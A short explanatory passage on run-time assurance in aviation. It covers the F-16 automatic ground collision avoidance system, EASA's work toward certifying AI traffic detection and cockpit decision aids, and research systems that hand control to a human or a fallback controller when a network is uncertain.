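The clearest example of run-time assurance in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which ASTM uses as a worked example. The system lets the pilot fly until a crash into the ground is imminent, then has an autopilot pull the aircraft away and returns control once the path is clear. The pilot is the unpredictable controller here. The system doesn't use network uncertainty, and the danger is much easier to measure than a shrinking stability margin because the system can compare the aircraft's path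 with the terrain.

The artificial intelligence closest to approval in European aviation has been less involved in flight control. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's programme expected a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. AVweb describes a cockpit system, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty while the pilot makes the decisions. Neither system adjusts a controller in response to a network's uncertainty. The simulated racing car did, by handing over to a human driver, and the flying vehicle did much the same with a Gaussian process, but both were research experiments.
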